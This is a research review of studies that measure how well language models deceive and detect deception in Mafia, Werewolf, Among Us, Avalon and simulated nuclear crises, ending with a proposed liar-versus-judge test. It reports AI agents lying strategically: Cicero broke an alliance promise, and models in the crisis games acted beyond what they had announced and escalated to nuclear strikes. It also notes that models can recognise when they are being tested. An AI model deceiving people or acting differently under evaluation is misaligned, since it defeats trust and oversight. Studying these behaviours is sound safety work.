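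These hiders blocked the seekers' view and never had to make them believe anything false. Later agents could also talk. In 2022 Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of repeat players in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta had trained it to be mostly honest, but Peter Park and colleagues later described a game in which it agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised to defend England. *Lies We Can See* (2026) puts agents in a Minecraft world where they see images and can mislead each other by what they do as well as by what they say.

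### Games with a hidden liar

In social deduction games such as Mafia and Werewolf, a few players have a secret role and the others try to identify them by talking and voting. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) was an early test of language models in a game of this kind, where one player secretly murders the others. In 18 of 24 pairings of models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the more advanced model was the better killer, apparently because it was more persuasive. This shows that the more advanced models were better at deceiving, but not whether deception improved faster than detection.

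Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced Mafia to a single argument. Mini-Mafia has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. The mafioso kills one villager, and the detective learns who did it. The three survivors talk for two rounds and vote, so the remaining villager has to decide whom to believe. Ten models played 14,000 games in different combinations, and a short formula predicted the results well:

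logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*).

Here *p* is the mafioso's chance of winning, and logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). *m* is how well the mafioso deceives, *d* is how well the detective conveys the truth, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference.

When *m* − *d* is −1, raising the villager's *v* from 1 to 2 lowers the mafioso's chance of winning from 27% to 12%. When the mafioso is the better arguer and *m* − *d* is +1, the same change raises that chance from 73% to 88%. A villager with a higher *v* responds more to good arguments and so does worse when the liar has them, which means *v* isn't purely an ability to detect lies. Because *v* and *m* have different units, the formula also can't show which ability improves faster.

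Models differed widely in how well they played the game. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, which is no better than guessing. Larger models had no consistent advantage. Speaking order also mattered, and detectives did 7 percentage points better when they spoke last.

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that deception improves faster than detection. They ran 100 games of Werewolf, each with two werewolves, four villagers, a seer who can learn other players' roles and a doctor who can protect someone. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers' side won 10, and 20 had no winner.

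The rules favor the werewolves, so this result alone doesn't show that they lied well. If the players had exiled somebody at random every day, and the seer and doctor had done nothing, the villagers' side would have won only about 23% of games. The villagers did worse than that, perhaps partly because an exile needed a majority.

The detection results are also hard to interpret. When players flagged a statement as deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time. But the speakers had marked 69% of their own statements as deceptive, so by that count random flags would have been right about 69% of the time. The paper also gives conflicting statement counts, 7,320 in the summary and 324 in the results. The results pool all the games, so they don't show how either ability changes from one model to the next.

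Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared AI liars with human ones in *Hidden in Plain Text*. GPT-4o agents played 35 games of Mafia, and GPT-4-Turbo read the transcripts and guessed which two players were the mafia. GPT-4-Turbo did the same for 28 games between people.

| GPT-4-Turbo's guesses | AI games | Chance level | Human games | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mafioso right | 52.3% | 37.8% | 58.6% | 40.3% |
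| Both right | 8.1% | 2.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people, but the evidence is weak. With so few games, a six-point gap could easily be chance, and on the fourth day of play the AI mafia were easier to find than the human ones. The transcripts also differed in length as well as in the quality of the lies, with messages averaging 110 words for AI players and six for human players. The experiment can't show a trend because it used one old model to lie and another to judge.

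*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of models, with 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. Five other language models judged whether single statements came from an ordinary werewolf or an ordinary villager. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The werewolves used more words expressing both certainty and uncertainty. They also seemed more emotional, but nearly all of that difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence." Nobody checked which statements were true, and werewolves know who their teammates are, so the judges may have picked up signs of inside knowledge rather than lying. The five judges came from different developers, so the spread in their scores doesn't show that newer models detect better.

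### Opposite results from Among Us

Two studies used the video game Among Us to compare many models at both deceiving others and detecting deception, and their results suggest opposite conclusions. In the game, crewmates do chores on a spaceship while impostors pretend to do chores and secretly kill crewmates. When somebody finds a body, the survivors meet, talk and vote on whom to eject.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, ran 2,054 games with 18 models, with five crewmates and two impostors in each game. They gave each model one Elo rating for its wins as an impostor and another for its wins as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the rest, but smaller models were about as good at playing crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that frontier progress was improving deception but not detection.

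Wins are a rough measure of either ability. Crewmates can win by finishing their chores without identifying anyone, and impostors can win by running out the clock. The games also mixed models at random in teams of five crewmates and two impostors. Even if a model were equally good at both roles, its skill would probably affect its impostor rating more, because an impostor has fewer teammates.

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured beliefs directly by having players state their suspicions at fixed points in each meeting. The thesis covers more than 8,700 games with 21 models. Crewmates' win-based ratings correlated strongly with their skill at detection (0.81), while impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with successful deception (0.22). Among models with public weights, larger ones were better at detection but not at deception. All 21 models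 scored negative on the thesis's measure of deception.

Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that deception rarely helped impostors win. Across 1,100 games, they mostly gave vague answers instead of outright lies.

Mirakhor also had each model play against copies of itself. Models that were better at finding impostors tended to be worse at surviving as impostors (correlation −0.62). As impostors, they faced crews of equally good detectors, and their own skill at lying evidently didn't make up for this. Of the results from these games, this one comes closest to showing what happens when both sides improve together, and it favors modeling over concealment.

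But the software in these games helped the crewmates. It gave players an organized memory and divided each debate into stages. Without the stages, crewmates' accuracy at ejecting impostors fell by 21.6 percentage points. A group that argues without such help might benefit less from better models.

Detection can also improve without a better language model. In Avalon, hidden evil players sabotage team quests. Suppose two of five players are evil and two quests fail, one by Alice and Bob and the other by Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain one evil player, so Eve is innocent. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) reports that two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 missed this inference.

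They therefore had a separate program track suspicion by calculating probabilities from votes and quest results, and used a language model for the conversation. Teams of these agents won 75% of games on average, against 71% for teams of the full-size DeepSeek-R1, and produced less than a tenth as much text. In games with people, the agent won 67% of the time. It played only on the good side, and nobody built a similar aid for the liars.

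### Signals and actions in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated crises between two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides chose at the same time. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 450 is the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

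| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions within 50 points of the announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Forecasts within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Average forecast error | 85 points | 149 points | 97 points |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Claude built up trust at low levels of escalation, where its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. It then used that trust in the middle range (200 to 500 points), where it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see a record of these mismatches but didn't adjust.

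GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned to expect that. When a deadline was approaching and defeat was likely, it surprised them by becoming far more aggressive. On the final turn of one game, Gemini predicted a large conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident then turned into all-out war. Gemini had read GPT-5.2's past behavior correctly, but the deadline had changed GPT-5.2's intentions.

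Twenty-one games are too few for firm conclusions. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the change. The study included only one model from each company, so the results can't show whether prediction or deception improves faster as models become more capable. It would also help to know how well a forecaster would do by assuming that the opponent will repeat its last move.

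The simulation is also weak evidence about whether better modeling would prevent wars. One side's territorial gain was the other's loss, and the side that escalated further gained territory. So, unlike in Fearon's model, there was no bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting, and an accurate forecast mainly helped an AI model win. No AI model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When Claude played itself, both sides rated each other as highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

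### Measuring both abilities on one scale

A fair comparison needs a simpler task than any of these, and the online game in *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) is a good starting point. A player questions two AI agents, one of which is allowed to lie, and then says which one that was. Players were right in 56.6% of 415 sessions. The deceptive agent gave shorter, vaguer and less helpful answers, and a simple rule based on those differences identified it 75.6% of the time.

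Researchers could replace the human player with language models of different ages, and have every model serve as the liar and as the judge against every other. The honest agent should be the same model as the liar and have the same information, so that only the lying distinguishes them. Guessing would give 50%, and the judge's accuracy would be equivalent to an AUROC. With one old and one new model, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

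| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old liar | 70% | 86% |
| New liar | 56% | 78% |

In this example the new model lies better, since the old judge's accuracy against it falls from 70% to 56%. It also judges better, since its accuracy against the old liar is 86%. When both sides are new, the judge is right 78% of the time instead of 70%, so detection has improved more. With many models, researchers could fit a formula in which the logit of the judge's accuracy equals the judge's skill minus the liar's. This would put both skills on the same scale, so researchers could compare how much each grows from older to newer models.

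The answer might change with the evidence available, so the researchers should run the test both with and without records that the judge can check. They should also include a simple text classifier as a judge. If it caught liars that the language models missed, the text would still contain evidence of lying that better judges could learn to use. Newer models show more signs of recognizing when they are being tested, so a low score for lying may understate what a model could do outside the test.
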